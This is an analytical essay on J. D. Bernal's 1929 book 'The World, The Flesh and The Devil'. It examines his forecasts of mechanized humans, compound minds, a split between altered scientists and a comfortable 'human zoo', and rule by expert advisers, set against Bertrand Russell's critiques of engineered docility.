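# Bernal's Human Zoo and the Idea of a Comfortable but Powerless Humanity

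## Bernal's 1929 essay and its mechanized people

John Desmond Bernal (1901–1971) was an Irish physicist who used X-rays to work out how atoms are arranged in crystals. At twenty-seven, he published *The World, The Flesh and The Devil* (Bernal, 1929), a short book about humanity's distant future. He imagined that a minority of people, mostly scientists, would give up their bodies for machinery and move into space. The rest would stay on Earth in comfort, perhaps in what he called a "human zoo". Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence now describe a similar outcome, in which humans live well but no longer decide anything important. In Bernal's book, however, power belongs to humans who have altered themselves rather than to an artificial intelligence, and much of the essay explains how they would make these changes.

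### The author and the book

Bernal had little of his later fame in 1929. Slingsby, Barnes and colleagues recount in *John Desmond Bernal* (2021) that he worked at the Royal Institution in London from 1923 to 1927, where he determined the structure of graphite, and then moved to Cambridge as a lecturer in structural crystallography. The protein work that made him a founder of molecular biology came in the 1930s. The novelist C. P. Snow, a friend, writes in the biographical entry *Bernal, John Desmond* that Bernal arrived at university believing in both Catholicism and Marxism, could not reconcile them, and gave up Catholicism. Snow also remembered that in these early Cambridge years Bernal talked less about the chemistry of life than about metals and the prospect of making entirely new materials. The essay's first predictions concern such materials.

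The London publisher Kegan Paul brought out the essay in its To-day and To-morrow series, which ran to 110 short books between 1923 and 1931. According to Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931*, contributors described the present state of a subject and then projected it forward, usually by about a lifetime. Bernal looked much further ahead. His text fills sixty-four small pages in the 1970 reprint. The series had opened with *Daedalus*, in which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane forecast the future of human reproduction, and Philip Ball, in Literary Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild* (2019), reads Bernal's essay as a response to it. McCray's *Worldly Devils* (2015) reports that the Daily Herald covered the book under the headline "NO MORE SEX!" SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D* notes that the novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged the essay's influence in the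 preface to *Star Maker*. Ball considers it a forerunner of transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take people beyond the present limits of the body.

The title comes from Christian teaching, which names the world, the flesh and the devil as the three enemies of the soul. Bernal kept the three names but gave them new meanings. His "world" is the inanimate forces of nature, such as heat, cold, wind and water. The "flesh" covers animals, plants and above all the human body, with its diseases. The "devil" is people's inner desires and fears, their "imaginations and stupidities".

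### How Bernal made his predictions

The essay opens by distinguishing the future people want, which Bernal calls the future of desire, from the future that will happen whatever they want, which he calls the future of fate. He thinks human reason has never learnt to keep the two apart. A forecaster therefore has to put his own wishes aside. He also has to avoid an opposite mistake, which Bernal considers more insidious, of taking the accidents of his own society for permanent features of the universe. Wishes most distort forecasts of the near future, where we still feel for the people involved. We care less about the distant future, and the danger there is that we cannot imagine anything very different from what we know.

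Bernal bases his forecast on a rule from the geologist Charles Lyell rather than on wishes. The rule is that the present state of things and the forces at work in it already contain the future state. So Bernal extends the trends he can see, then adds the applications of present knowledge and the further knowledge that should follow along the same lines. He leaves out discoveries that nobody has yet imagined. He grants that one of these might well change the whole course of development, but thinks a forecaster who let this stop him could predict nothing.

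Prediction is also difficult because every field affects every other, and nobody can tell how fast each will advance. Bernal deals with this by "separating the variables". He takes physics, the body and the mind in turn, each time assuming progress in that one field while people stay the same in all other respects. He then combines the results. In the combined picture, each line of development must have reached the level the others require. One line may also make another unnecessary. For example, a synthetic food industry would serve no purpose if animals could run directly on a supply of blood.

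This method yields a rough sequence of events but no dates. It also runs into difficulty within the first topic. In the chapter on the world, Bernal has people living in hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, with perhaps twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants each. He concedes that people as they now are would have reason to find such a life extremely dull, so to make it plausible he has to borrow from the later chapters and assume that their interests have already changed. The mind gives him the most trouble. He judged the psychology of his day "hardly in a better state than physics in the time of Aristotle", so in the chapter on the devil he mainly asks what might hold back the other two kinds of progress.

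### From a human body to a compound mind

Bernal warns that readers should take his account of the altered body "rather as a fable", because surgery and biochemistry were too young to support an exact forecast. He argues for altering it largely on grounds of efficiency. Civilized people increasingly live by mental work, yet by his figure their limbs consume nine-tenths of the energy in their food, and need exercise as well. The machinery around them also requires more senses and hands than they have. Bernal thinks that changing the hereditary material, Haldane's favourite method, would be slow and eventually limited by flesh and blood. He considers surgery more direct, and less novel than it seems, since an ape that picks up a stone or a man who puts on spectacles has already added a foreign part to his working body. For Bernal, the decisive step is to put the foreign part inside the living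 tissue.

The first person to take that step in the fable is an eminent physiologist who has broken his neck or worn out his body beyond repair, and must choose between his body and his life. He gives up his body, and his brain is kept alive with fresh blood, which Bernal says experimenters had already managed with a dog. A brain left alone with its own thoughts would be as good as dead, so surgeons attach its nerves to electrical apparatus that exchanges messages with them. Bernal admits the example may be far-fetched. People might also make the change gradually, by connecting spare nerves to detectors for radio waves, X-rays or electrical currents.

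If the early operations led to a tolerable existence, the change could become "the regular culmination to ordinary life". A person would first spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in a natural body, free to pass the time in dancing, poetry and love-making, which Bernal calls the larval stage. In the "complicated and rather unpleasant" chrysalis stage that followed, surgeons would rework the existing organs and graft on new ones, which the patient would then have to learn to use. Each member of what Bernal calls mechanized humanity would therefore have lived a full human life before the operation, and would still have the same brain after it. Bernal leaves the question of whether everyone would have the operation for his last chapter.

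Bernal describes the new body as a short cylinder of some rigid, probably fibrous material. Inside it the brain floats in fluid at a constant temperature, and an artificial heart, lung and digestive system outside the cylinder supplies it with blood. The eyes look into an optical box that can switch between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. Microphones serve the ear, and smell and taste become instruments for chemical testing. The limbs resemble those of a crustacean and range from tiny manipulators to powerful levers. Other organs repair the body's organs. Many of the senses and tools need no fixed attachment, since they can work at a great distance and different people can use them in turn. The brains might then hardly move, which Bernal considers safer.

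Bernal regards the next development as a much more fundamental break. If surgeons can connect a nerve to an electrical device, they can use that device to connect it to another person's brain, by wire or radio. At first people would use these links to exchange thoughts more efficiently when working together. In time the links would become permanent, and several brains would function as one organism, a compound mind. Each member would keep some individuality, because the connections within a brain are denser than those between brains. But feelings would pass directly between members, and they would share their memories. Some members might specialize in perception, and others in keeping the rest in working order.

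A single mechanized person still dies when the brain cells give out, after three hundred or perhaps a thousand years. But a compound mind of linked brains lives on, barring some catastrophe, because new members replace the old ones, and each old member shares its memories and feelings with the others before it dies.

The brain itself is replaced last. Manufactured living material takes over simpler functions such as memory and reflex, and the brain spreads out into separate but connected groups of cells. Every part can now be repaired or replaced. (The online transcription of Bernal's chapter misprints "now" as "not" here, which reverses the sense.) Bernal writes that even replacing an organic brain cell with a synthetic device "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness". The original human substance gradually dwindles until it survives perhaps as a curious relic. Beyond that he can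 only guess, imagining a humanity of atoms scattered through space and communicating by radiation.

In *The Man of the Future* (1929), a reviewer for New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News complained that Bernal had failed to distinguish the brain from the personality. The complaint is fair, since Bernal asserts without argument that consciousness would continue through all these replacements. The assertion matters because the finished minds might contain nothing organic. They would then differ from artificial intelligences in their history, having begun as people and changed by degrees. If the continuity failed at some point, humanity would have built its own replacement instead of transforming itself. Bernal does not consider that possibility. His essay also contains no machine that thinks for itself. The nearest thing is artificial life, which he expects people to keep "ancillary to human activity"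 and not to let evolve freely except in experiments.

### Is the unaltered body a dead end?

Bernal expected readers to find his mechanized man monstrous, and he raised a practical objection on their behalf, that the surgery might be unnecessary. People with ordinary bodies might get all the extra control they need from very responsive external machines.

Bernal concedes that in the early stages a transformed man might perform worse than a healthy normal one, but replies that "he would still be better off than a dead man". Later, he argues, human physiology and psychology must become the limit on further development, and from then on the mechanized man has a definite advantage. He therefore concludes that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end" and that mechanical man continues the true line of evolution.

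Cosma Shalizi, who put an annotated edition of the essay online in the 1990s, calls this "balderdash" in a note signed CRS. He argues that if a brain in a cylinder can control flexible machines, so can a person with hands, which removes the physiological argument. The psychological argument also fails, because the man in the cylinder has the same brain as before and would probably think worse with it. Brains evolved together with bodies, and upsetting one upsets the other, as a fever shows. Shalizi expects madness or warped emotions, a bad trade for "the dubious privilege of turning your nose into a spectrometer". Bernal had said that tools are already in effect parts of the human body, and Shalizi replies that the tools can then evolve while the body stays as it is.

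This objection seems right when applied to the single brain in its cylinder. Being better off than dead is a good reason for a dying person to have the operation, and most patients in Bernal's scheme would be old, but it is no reason to think the patient will outperform healthy people. Bernal also admits, two chapters later, that the effects on the mind are unpredictable and could "wreck the whole organism", though he thinks they could equally bring a large gain in mental power.

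Bernal has a better answer in parts of the essay that Shalizi's note does not discuss. Joining brains into a compound mind, or replacing a brain's cells with better ones, changes the brain itself. If such minds work, they could pass limits that no outside tool removes. But this does not show that the body has to go. Linking brains requires a connection to the nerves, and a person could presumably have one fitted and keep his arms and legs. Bernal's strongest reason for discarding the body is the move into space, where someone who needs little oxygen or food can do without the elaborate globes that keep ordinary people alive. That advantage mostly disappears on Earth, so the "dead end" claim is much more convincing about who will settle space than about who will think best there on Earth.

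Shalizi's alternative, in which the tools improve indefinitely while the people who use them stay the same, also assumes that those people remain in charge.

### What has an even chance

At the start of his last chapter, Bernal admits that his general scheme is somehow hard to believe as a whole, plausible as each part may seem. In it, people colonize space, mechanize their bodies and set up what is virtually a new species, or several. He then says that he does believe in the scheme, to the extent that "it, or something like it, has about an even chance of occurring". He did not calculate this figure. He promises to justify it by analysing causes at work in the present, but the analysis contains no further odds.

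Bernal's even chance applies to the general scheme, so it is only an upper limit on the probability of the human zoo. The zoo appears eight pages later, as something that "might" happen, and it requires more than the scheme does. Humanity would have to divide into an altered and an unaltered part, and the altered part would have to leave the other alive and keep it under observation. Bernal later calls this arrangement "a possible and probable solution", but he doesn't put a number on it.

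## How one humanity would become two

Bernal arrives at the idea of a divided humanity by asking what people would do once they had everything they needed. In his last chapter he looks for the "effective purpose" of the human race as it stood in 1929. He sets aside the answer that people exist for the glory of God because, even if true, it applies equally to the rest of creation. He looks instead to history and economics, and finds his answer by comparing people with insects. Insect societies, as the entomologist William Morton Wheeler had pointed out, exist mainly to reproduce, while human societies exist mainly to feed their members and keep them comfortable.

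Bernal thought that capitalist firms and Soviet planners, both working methodically, had nearly solved the problem of producing and distributing necessities. Stupidity and separate interests might delay plenty for centuries, but he believed it would come. Humanity would then have to find something else to do or live without such an occupation.

### After plenty

Bernal had already described two possible futures in his chapter on the devil. He takes from Freudian psychology the idea that scientific and artistic work draws its energy from more primitive, unsatisfied desires. If so, a better psychology might end science by making people happy. They could spend all their energy on eating, drinking, friendship, love-making, dancing and singing, and humanity might stay like that permanently. He calls this life "Melanesian", after a European stereotype of the Pacific islands. Alternatively, people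 freed from inner conflict might gain more mental energy than they lost, and live lives that were both fully human and fully intellectual.

Bernal favours the second possibility because it fits Freud's more recent theory, in which analysis or education brings a person's ideals into line with reality and uses their primitive drives. He concludes that a healthy, intelligent humanity would never be content to keep repeating itself and would transform the universe and itself.

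The Freudian part of Bernal's argument has aged badly, as he later recognized. In a 1968 foreword, he still called the section on the devil the most important in the book, but found it too Freudian. He also thought that the closing chapters, where he makes the case for a divided humanity, needed the most alteration. Without Freud, he still expects that some people would want to find things out after everyone had enough to eat. That seems a safe assumption, and his argument needs little more, because he next asks whether everyone would develop in this way or only some.

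### Why only a part of humanity would change

On Bernal's account, primates developed intelligence as a means of getting what they wanted in a world that was becoming harder to live in, but a means can become an end. Some primitive plants took up eating and became animals that live to eat, and people may similarly come to "live to think instead of thinking to live". Such changes seldom involve a whole population. Bernal remarks that "more fish remain in the sea than ever came out of it". In evolution, one promising development tends to expand in place of older forms, or even at their expense. By analogy, only a minority of people would take up thinking as a way of life.

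He sees a difficulty straight away. The analogy would be overwhelming if man were an ordinary species, but for the first time in history humanity is virtually one society, and he knows of no precedent for a new type arising from the middle of a single society. His answer is that a society could still give rise to another society, which would start as a part of it and gradually become more distinct. (He also allows that humanity might neither develop nor divide, and that its fortunes might simply go up and down for thousands of years. He leaves this case aside because nothing further would follow from it.)

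History also seems to count against a lasting division. Classes and cultures have often risen so far above the rest that the gap looked permanent, and each time it closed. Bernal's explanation is that the aristocrats differed only superficially from everybody else and were not progressing in a way that increased their lead. They either fell or saw their advantages spread until everyone had them. He thought the second was happening to the Western elite of his own day, whose culture every eastern country was copying rapidly and successfully.

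Scientists could be different. In earlier centuries they worked alone or in small groups, but industry made them more numerous and brought them closer together. Bernal grants that if they ever stopped increasing their power over nature, they would turn into "a perfectly ordinary aristocracy". But if they went on to alter their bodies, the difference would no longer be superficial, and there would be "an effective bar" between altered and unaltered humanity. He calls this split into two lasting types "di-morphism".

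This bar is less solid than Bernal suggests. It stops movement in one direction, since a mechanized person cannot get the old body back. But an unaltered person can still have the operation unless somebody prevents it, and surgical techniques spread between countries much as manners and machinery do. Shalizi's objection, in the note signed CRS, narrows the gap further, because if people with ordinary hands can run the same machines, they can keep up without an operation. The bar would hold in both directions only if something else kept the two populations apart.

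The fish that stayed behind at least lived in a different place from the animals that left. In *Biological and Cultural Evolution*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (2019) explains that a species splits when some of its members become genetically isolated and stop interbreeding with the rest. This happens most easily in small populations, where genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies, is much faster. Dyson gives the rate of drift as inversely proportional to the square root of the population's size, which makes it negligible in a species of millions or billions. He also argues that culture replaced biology as the main force in evolution about fifty thousand years ago, and that evolution then shifted from splitting species to unifying them. If he is right, Bernal had good reason to worry about the single society, and a new species was very unlikely to appear in a connected humanity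 of two billion.

Space might provide the isolation. Bernal expects conditions there to differ enough from Earth's to cause evolutionary changes even in people who never had surgery. By Dyson's rule, genes would drift about 280 times as fast in one of Bernal's hollow globes, with 25,000 inhabitants, as in a population of two billion. But Dyson expects drift to dominate only in populations of tens or hundreds, and the globes are not isolated, because Bernal has ships constantly carrying people between them and the Earth.

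Dyson saw a more political use for the distance. In a 1972 lecture in honour of Bernal, he said that dispersal into space would allow the species to split "without intolerable strife and social disruption". According to Foresight Institute's *Freeman Dyson on New Species of Humans*, he later called the splitting of humanity inevitable, thought it would be a disaster to allow it without restraint, and wrote that "one planet is not enough" for all the varieties of mind and body that might evolve. Distance could well keep the peace between two groups, but it would not make them two species while people kept travelling and marrying between them.

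The fish analogy still makes it plausible that some people could take up a new way of life without the rest following. But it gives no reason to think the two groups would stay apart, so Bernal has to rely on the surgery and the move into space to explain why they would.

### Ten per cent of the world

In Bernal's account, the group that would separate would include scientists and people who shared their outlook. He expects this class of experts and technicians to make up about a tenth of humanity, but he does not explain where the figure comes from.

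In October 1929 the Evening Star's *World's Population* (1929) printed the League of Nations' latest total, 1.95 billion people. Later estimates are slightly higher. The U.S. Census Bureau lists United Nations figures of 1.86 billion for 1920 and 2.07 billion for 1930, which puts 1929 at about 2.05 billion if growth was steady. In *How many people on earth?*, Federico and Tena-Junguito (2023) cite an estimate of 2.03 billion for 1929 and warn that the figures for much of Africa were guesswork. Ten per cent of the world's population was therefore between 195 and 205 million people, somewhat fewer than the 235 million the League counted in the Americas. The number would be greater by the time of any separation, since Bernal expected the Earth to support a much larger population.

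There were far fewer than two hundred million scientists in 1929, so most of the group would have to be technicians, engineers and sympathizers. If they all moved into space with their natural bodies, they would fill about 6,500 to 10,000 globes, since Bernal allows twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants for each.

The figure of a tenth fits poorly with Bernal's earlier chapter on the world. In that chapter, space navigators settle the globes first, followed by scientists and finally by anyone dissatisfied with life on Earth, and Bernal looks ahead to a time when "the greater portion of human beings" live in them. Both statements could be true at different dates, because a tenth of humanity with the resources of the whole solar system could eventually outnumber the people it left behind. But the dissatisfied need not be scientists or have the surgery. The human zoo depends on the division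 between altered and unaltered people matching, at least roughly, the division between space and Earth, and it would not match if large numbers of unaltered people lived in space.

Bernal's reason for changing only a minority was political. He expected most people to loathe the changes he described, and admitted in the chapter on the devil that he had felt the same distaste while imagining them. He foresaw a conflict between "humanizers" and "mechanizers". The mechanizers had always won so far, because each technical change gave more power to the people making it. But faster change also provokes a more violent reaction, and the mechanizers would lose if public hostility grew faster than their power. He therefore suggested that neither side might win and that humanity might instead split, with one part developing a "fully-balanced humanity" and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it".

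In the last chapter Bernal adds that any attempt to change the bulk of the population would inevitably cause a struggle, and that separating a minority would avoid this and reduce hostility. With peace, plenty and freedom, and with scientific advisers quietly running things, most people might be content to leave alone the "fanatical but useful people" who distorted their bodies or blew themselves into space. If they later realized that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to act. Even if a movement wiped out science on Earth, people would already be carrying it on in space.

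### What ties scientists to other people

Bernal raises two obstacles to the split he describes. Science depends on people outside it, and scientists feel they belong with everyone else.

In 1929, experiments needed more and more technical help, and laboratories were coming to resemble factories, with many purely routine workers. Bernal compares the scientist of his day to a hunter working alone or in a small party. He expects future research to be more like farming, with hundreds of people working to a plan for many years, including some who would never have entered science under the conditions of his day.

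Science also needs more and more first-class minds, and Bernal thinks the supply could conceivably fall short. Nobody can predict which ovum or infant will become a genius, or make a genius of any infant through education. Until somebody can, scientists have to look for talent in the whole population, which requires general education and the political changes that make it possible. This recruiting prevents scientists from becoming a closed caste.

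It also strengthens scientists' attachment to other people, which Bernal considers probably the stronger obstacle. Apart from their work, scientists are like everyone else, and nobody would be more shocked to hear that they were creating a new species and abandoning most of mankind. Even when they invent submarines, or the depth charges that sink them, they feel they are serving humanity. Bernal says dimorphism is impossible as long as scientists feel this way, but he adds that they do not control where science leads. The changes they cause may force them into positions they would never have chosen, and their curiosity may prove stronger than their humanity.

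Bernal expected both obstacles to weaken with time. Scientists lived in a "mendicant state", begging for funds, but he thought their technical importance was bound to bring them large sums to administer themselves. Scientific corporations might then become almost independent states and carry out their largest experiments without consulting an outside world that understood them less and less. He doubted that an ordinary capitalist country would let a scientific corporation grow so rich and powerful, so he thought a "complete proletarian dictatorship" would very probably have to come first. In a Soviet state that no longer feared capitalist attack, scientific institutions would gradually become the government. Scientists would come to identify with the progress of science more than with a class, a nation or the rest of humanity. The other citizens, brought up to place scientific values above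 moral and political ones, would be less likely to oppose them effectively. The balance might then shift towards a split almost unnoticed.

Funding for science did grow, but scientists did not gain independence with it. In *Red Scientist*, an essay on Bernal's politics, Rose and Rose (1999) report that in 1936 he put British spending on science at no more than 0.1 per cent of national product, and that by the 1960s developed countries were spending two to three per cent. The largest increase in Britain came during the Second World War, when scientists served their country, much as the inventors of the depth charge had, by working for the government on radar, civil defence and the atomic bomb.

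The Soviet route went worse, because the party governed science, the reverse of what Bernal predicted. Trofim Lysenko, a plant breeder who rejected genetics, won official control of Soviet biology in 1948 by announcing that Stalin had ruled in his favour. His chief opponent, the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, had died under arrest in 1943. The episode does not strictly refute Bernal, because his prediction was about a future Soviet state free from outside threat. But it shows that a government can give science great prestige and still decide which theories count as true, and Bernal offers no reason why a more secure government would give up that power.

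Bernal's own career also conflicted with his forecast that scientists would form a separate society. Through the 1930s he worked to organize scientists in a trade union, treating their interests as the same as other workers', and by 1938–39 he was chairing its executive. Rose and Rose add that radical critics now see scientists as divided between elite managers and researchers on casual contracts. People in such different positions would struggle to act as a single class, let alone found a society of their own.

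Independent funds would let the scientists hire outsiders without asking permission, but they would still need their help. Bernal could reasonably reply that his group of two hundred million, which already includes technicians, could do its own routine work. Talent is a harder problem, because if ability is spread evenly, a group that closes itself to nine-tenths of humanity loses nine-tenths of the gifted children in every generation. It could do without them only after learning to predict or produce genius, or after making altered brains so capable that natural talent no longer mattered. Writers on AI now ask a related question about how long governments and firms will need human labour, but Bernal's scientists need ordinary people for more than labour, because their successors come from the general population.

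The education Bernal describes makes separation less likely in one respect. People who learn from childhood that scientific values are the highest will resist science less, and more of them will want to become scientists. The scientists' advantages would then spread through the population, as he says those of every earlier aristocracy did.

### If everyone could have the operation

In the chapter on the flesh, Bernal describes an operation that follows a long larval stage, but he puts off the question of whether everyone should have it. He answers only indirectly in his last chapter, where he says that an attempt to change everybody would cause a struggle. That is a good reason not to force people, but it doesn't justify turning away those who ask, and there might be a great many of them. His argument that a mechanized man is better off than a dead one applies to anyone who is dying. Some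 would refuse from disgust or religious conviction, but nothing in the essay suggests that nine out of ten would.

In Bernal's scheme, the larval, unaltered stage lasts sixty to a hundred and twenty years, and mechanized life lasts three hundred to a thousand. If everyone accepted the operation and the number of births stayed constant, the unaltered would all be young people who had not yet had it. Mechanized people would outnumber them by roughly two and a half to one at the low end and seventeen to one at the high end, because the mechanized stage lasts so much longer.

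If the mechanized instead remained a tenth of a population of two billion, they would lose between about 200,000 and 670,000 members a year. If the other 1.8 billion lived to a hundred and twenty, about fifteen million of them would reach the end of their natural lives each year. Mechanized humanity would need fewer than one in twenty of these people to keep its numbers steady. Its share would therefore stay at ten per cent only if the rest either declined to be mechanized or had no chance to be.

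If everyone could have the operation, the dimorphism would be more like the difference between a caterpillar and a butterfly, which belong to one species. Every mechanized person would have lived a lifetime unaltered, and every unaltered person could expect to be mechanized later. The old might still rule the young, and their interests might differ greatly, but no class of people would be permanently left behind.

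The life cycle exposes another weakness in the comparison with fish. The animals that came ashore had offspring like themselves, but children do not inherit the results of surgery. Bernal leaves reproduction to the larval stage and gives mechanized people no way to produce others who are mechanized from birth. They could raise children in artificial wombs, which he expects people to use anyway, but on his own timetable those children would spend at least sixty years as ordinary human beings. There would then be unaltered people in space as well as on Earth. A compound mind also needs recruits until synthetic parts have replaced its members' brain cells.

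In his last chapter, Bernal describes the split in two ways and doesn't choose between them. In the first, the scientists become a new species and leave humanity behind. In the second, "the humanity that counts" changes as a whole, and only those "too stupid or too stubborn to change" remain as they were. The stubborn have presumably been offered the change and refused it, but excluding people for stupidity requires somebody to decide who is fit for the operation. Bernal expects the medical profession that performs it to come quickly under the control of people who have already had it, and he doesn't say whom those people would accept.

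## How the majority would be governed and kept content

In Bernal's account, governments keep their formal authority but come to depend on scientists who officially only advise them, without anyone seizing power. Most people live comfortably and take little interest in how decisions are made. The advisers are human, at first with ordinary bodies, and no thinking machine takes part in governing. Bernal describes the arrangement in about a dozen sentences of his last chapter, partly as a reply to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had imagined something similar and thought it dreadful.

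### From advice to government

Bernal thought the change had already begun. America, China and Russia, which he called the new nations, were consciously adapting to the idea that scientific experts might run the world. The experts' committees would start as advisory bodies, and he wrote that they "will probably never become anything else". But with every advance towards "a more rational psychology", he expected the power of advice to increase and the power of force to decrease in proportion. He also expected people to widen their idea of private interest until it included some consideration of humanity. Together, these changes would tend to "center real sovereignty in advisory bodies". A minister in such a state could still reject the advice, but he would seldom have grounds for doing so and would have no better source to consult.

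Some evidence for this appeared soon afterwards. Russell's *The Scientific Outlook* (1931) quotes a leading article from *Nature*, which credited the League of Nations' expert committees with schemes that rescued Austria from bankruptcy and settled a million and a half refugees. The committees had no legislative authority, but a bankrupt state can hardly ignore the people arranging its rescue, so the example may be better evidence of the power of money than of the power of advice.

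Russell's own example, the management of currency and credit, is more convincing. He argues in *The Scientific Outlook* that nobody can put such questions to voters in a sensible form, so the only way to change policy is to persuade the officials who run the central banks. If those officials are mistaken, "very few people will know it". Experts can gain this kind of power without any advance in psychology, because nobody else can check their work.

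Bernal doesn't explain what a more rational psychology would do. It might make ordinary people more rational, so that they would follow good advice because they understood it and could still reject bad advice. Or it might make the advisers more persuasive, so that people would follow good and bad advice alike. The use of force would decline in both cases. In *Icarus or The Future of Science*, Russell (1924) defined the "intensity of organization" in a person's life as the proportion of his acts determined by "the orders or advice of some group". By that measure, a society that replaces its police with persuasive advisers may control its members as closely as before.

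In Bernal's scheme, the advisers keep the world running as "an efficient food and comfort machine" and also investigate nature "for themselves", so they have an interest separate from the public's. Bernal doesn't say which job would come first if a large experiment and the food supply needed the same resources, perhaps because he expected there to be plenty for both.

### Having enough and being made content

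Bernal gives two reasons why the majority would accept this government. First, a prosperous humanity, enjoying its bodies, practising the arts and patronizing the religions, might be happy to leave the machine that provides for it "in other and more efficient hands". Second, he says discoveries in psychology and physiology will let the rulers direct the masses into "harmless occupations" and maintain "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom".

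People who are content because they have enough can change their minds. If the food gets worse or the advisers become overbearing, they will complain, and the advisers will learn that something has gone wrong. This gives the majority some hold over its rulers. It would lose that hold if its contentment were engineered, because people would stay content however badly the machine ran.

It is also unclear why Bernal's rulers would need engineered docility if comfort kept people quiet. A possible reason, though Bernal doesn't draw the connection himself, is his belief that a healthy humanity would never be content to repeat itself. If he is right, comfort alone would not keep such people quiet for long, and the rulers would need to engineer docility as well. The majority would then be content because its rulers had kept it from developing as he thought a healthy humanity naturally would.

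Bernal gives no details of how the rulers would produce docility, but Russell's *The Scientific Outlook* gives many. Russell imagines a world government of experts that educates ordinary children to be "docile, industrious, punctual, thoughtless, and contented", and probably considers contentment the most important. Biochemists choose the children's diet, and psychologists work out which upbringing causes the fewest complexes. The children spend much of their time outdoors and do little book-learning, and a single teacher can give the same lesson to a whole country by radio or cinema. As adults they work short hours without fear of poverty, and after work the government supplies amusements that prevent discontented thoughts.

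Much of this would be good for the children, which makes the two kinds of contentment hard to tell apart in practice. A healthy diet and a secure job make people content by giving them what they need, but the same government could also use them to make people obedient. Russell's experts are stricter about culture than Bernal's. In *The Scientific Outlook*, serious students of history need a permit to read *Hamlet* and the general public may not read it, whereas Bernal's majority can practise whatever arts and religions it likes.

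After the Second World War, Russell added in *The Impact of Science on Society* that the method depends on secrecy. He joked that social psychologists would experiment on classes of schoolchildren to find out how to convince them that snow is black, and how much this would cost per head. Governments would keep the results to themselves, and the populace "will not be allowed to know how its convictions were generated". Once the technique was perfected, a government that had controlled education for a generation would need neither armies nor policemen. Bernal's "appearance of perfect freedom" could then mean that people do as they wish, but somebody else has decided what they wish for. Contentment that comes from having enough should survive a full explanation of its source, but Russell evidently thought that engineered contentment might not.

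### The prospect that appalled Russell

Bernal saw that other rulers could use these methods too. If "the present rulers" of 1929 used them, he says, the result would be a prospect that "so appalls Mr. Bertrand Russell". He doesn't name a book, but he almost certainly means Russell's *Icarus*, a reply to Haldane's essay *Daedalus*. He alludes to both a few sentences earlier, when he says that the dreams of Daedalus and the doom of Icarus may both be fulfilled. This is still an inference, since Bernal had also read Russell's *Sceptical Essays*, which he cites in an earlier chapter for a different prediction, that people will lose hope in physics and turn to metaphysics. Russell's *The Scientific Outlook* describes the prospect at much greater length, but it came out two years too late to be Bernal's source.

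Near the end of *Icarus*, Russell turns to the ductless glands, whose secretions seemed at the time to explain most differences in temperament. Doctors might soon be able to make people timid or quick-tempered by injection. In a society ruled by a few, the state could then give the children of the powerful "the disposition required for command" and the children of workers the disposition to obey. Even the most eloquent socialist speaker could do nothing against the injections. Russell foresees one difficulty, that the state would also want its submissive subjects to be ferocious towards foreign enemies, but he trusts official science to solve it. He adds that the gland theory might prove wrong, but his argument requires only that physiology will some day find a way to control emotion.

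Some of the details were wrong, but Russell's main objection concerns the people who would use the technique. He argues that "a reform, once achieved, is handed over to the average citizen", whereas scientists who propose one tend to imagine that people like themselves will administer it. Campaigners for women's suffrage had similarly pictured the future woman voter as an ardent feminist, and socialists expected idealists to run the socialist state. Russell thought elderly medical officials would probably breed a population convenient for its rulers and incapable of initiative. Those who controlled emotion would have power beyond anything the Jesuits dreamed of, but would be no more sensible than the people in charge of education in 1924.

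Russell did not expect scientists to be an exception either. He jokingly imagines a secret society of physiologists who kidnap all the world's rulers on one day and inject them with benevolence. The plan fails because the physiologists would have to inject themselves first, or they would prefer to win titles and fortunes by injecting ferocity into army recruits. His point is that technical knowledge gives people more power to carry out their aims without improving those aims.

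### Would such a state last?

In his reply to Russell, Bernal grants that non-scientists could set up a state of this kind but calls it "essentially unstable". The rulers would gradually become less efficient, and the intelligent people they had shut out of power would rebel more and more effectively, until there was a revolution. Such a state could last only if the rulers were scientists themselves.

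If docility is perfect, nobody will rebel, whoever is in charge. Bernal needs the treatment to keep people docile only when scientists rule. His best defence is that rulers who don't understand the treatment must rely on people who do, and those people could stop giving it. But a government can give its specialists little reason to stop. *The Scientific Outlook* observes that any prudent government will favour the experts it depends on and take pains to keep them loyal. It describes most scientists as "citizens first, and servants of truth only in the second place". The Soviet biologists who submitted to Lysenko later showed that a government with little scientific understanding can keep scientists in line.

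Russell also questioned whether a scientific government needs scientists in it. In *The Scientific Outlook*, he notes that Napoleon appointed the mathematician Laplace to his government and had to dismiss him for incompetence. Russell calls a government scientific to the extent that it can produce the results it intends, so a government of non-scientists could qualify if it employed scientists well.

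Russell agreed with Bernal that the original rulers would probably lose control. In *The Scientific Outlook* they grow soft and lazy, like the Merovingian kings of the early Middle Ages, and let the experts take over their powers. The experts may leave democratic forms in place, so that politicians and rich men still believe they are in charge. Bernal expected a revolution at this point, while Russell expected a quiet transfer of power, which is closer to Bernal's own account of how advisers come to rule. They largely agree about who would end up governing but disagree about whether the change would be an improvement. Bernal has no real answer on this point, because scientists would not necessarily use power better just because they kept it longer.

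In *The Scientific Outlook*, the rulers promote gifted working-class children to their ranks, usually before the age of six. An older child of exceptional ability may also join the rulers if he gives up his former companions. If he stays loyal to his companions, the rulers reluctantly send him to "the lethal chamber". Bernal's scientists also recruit talent from the whole population, which would help keep them in power by leaving fewer gifted people to lead a revolt.

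Bernal also argues that the scientists' state could survive only "by perpetually increasing its power over the non-living and living environment". If that power stopped growing, the state would decline into pedantry and lose its lead, as earlier aristocracies had.

*The Scientific Outlook* gives good reasons to think that discovery would stop. In the society it describes, the heads of research are elderly and satisfied that they know the fundamentals of their subjects. A young researcher with a revolutionary idea tries cautiously to interest his professor, fails, and keeps quiet until he has authority of his own, by which time he has probably forgotten the idea. Technical work flourishes, but in the long run "discovery will be killed by respect for authority". Bernal knew of the danger. He says that pedantry and bureaucracy can be made to vanish once people understand how they arise, but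 he doesn't say how. In the same chapter he suggests that the Roman, Spanish and Chinese empires achieved peace through submission to authority, and that people lost their "self-reliance and creative ability" as a result. The docility he describes two chapters later would presumably have the same effect on the population from which the scientists have to recruit.

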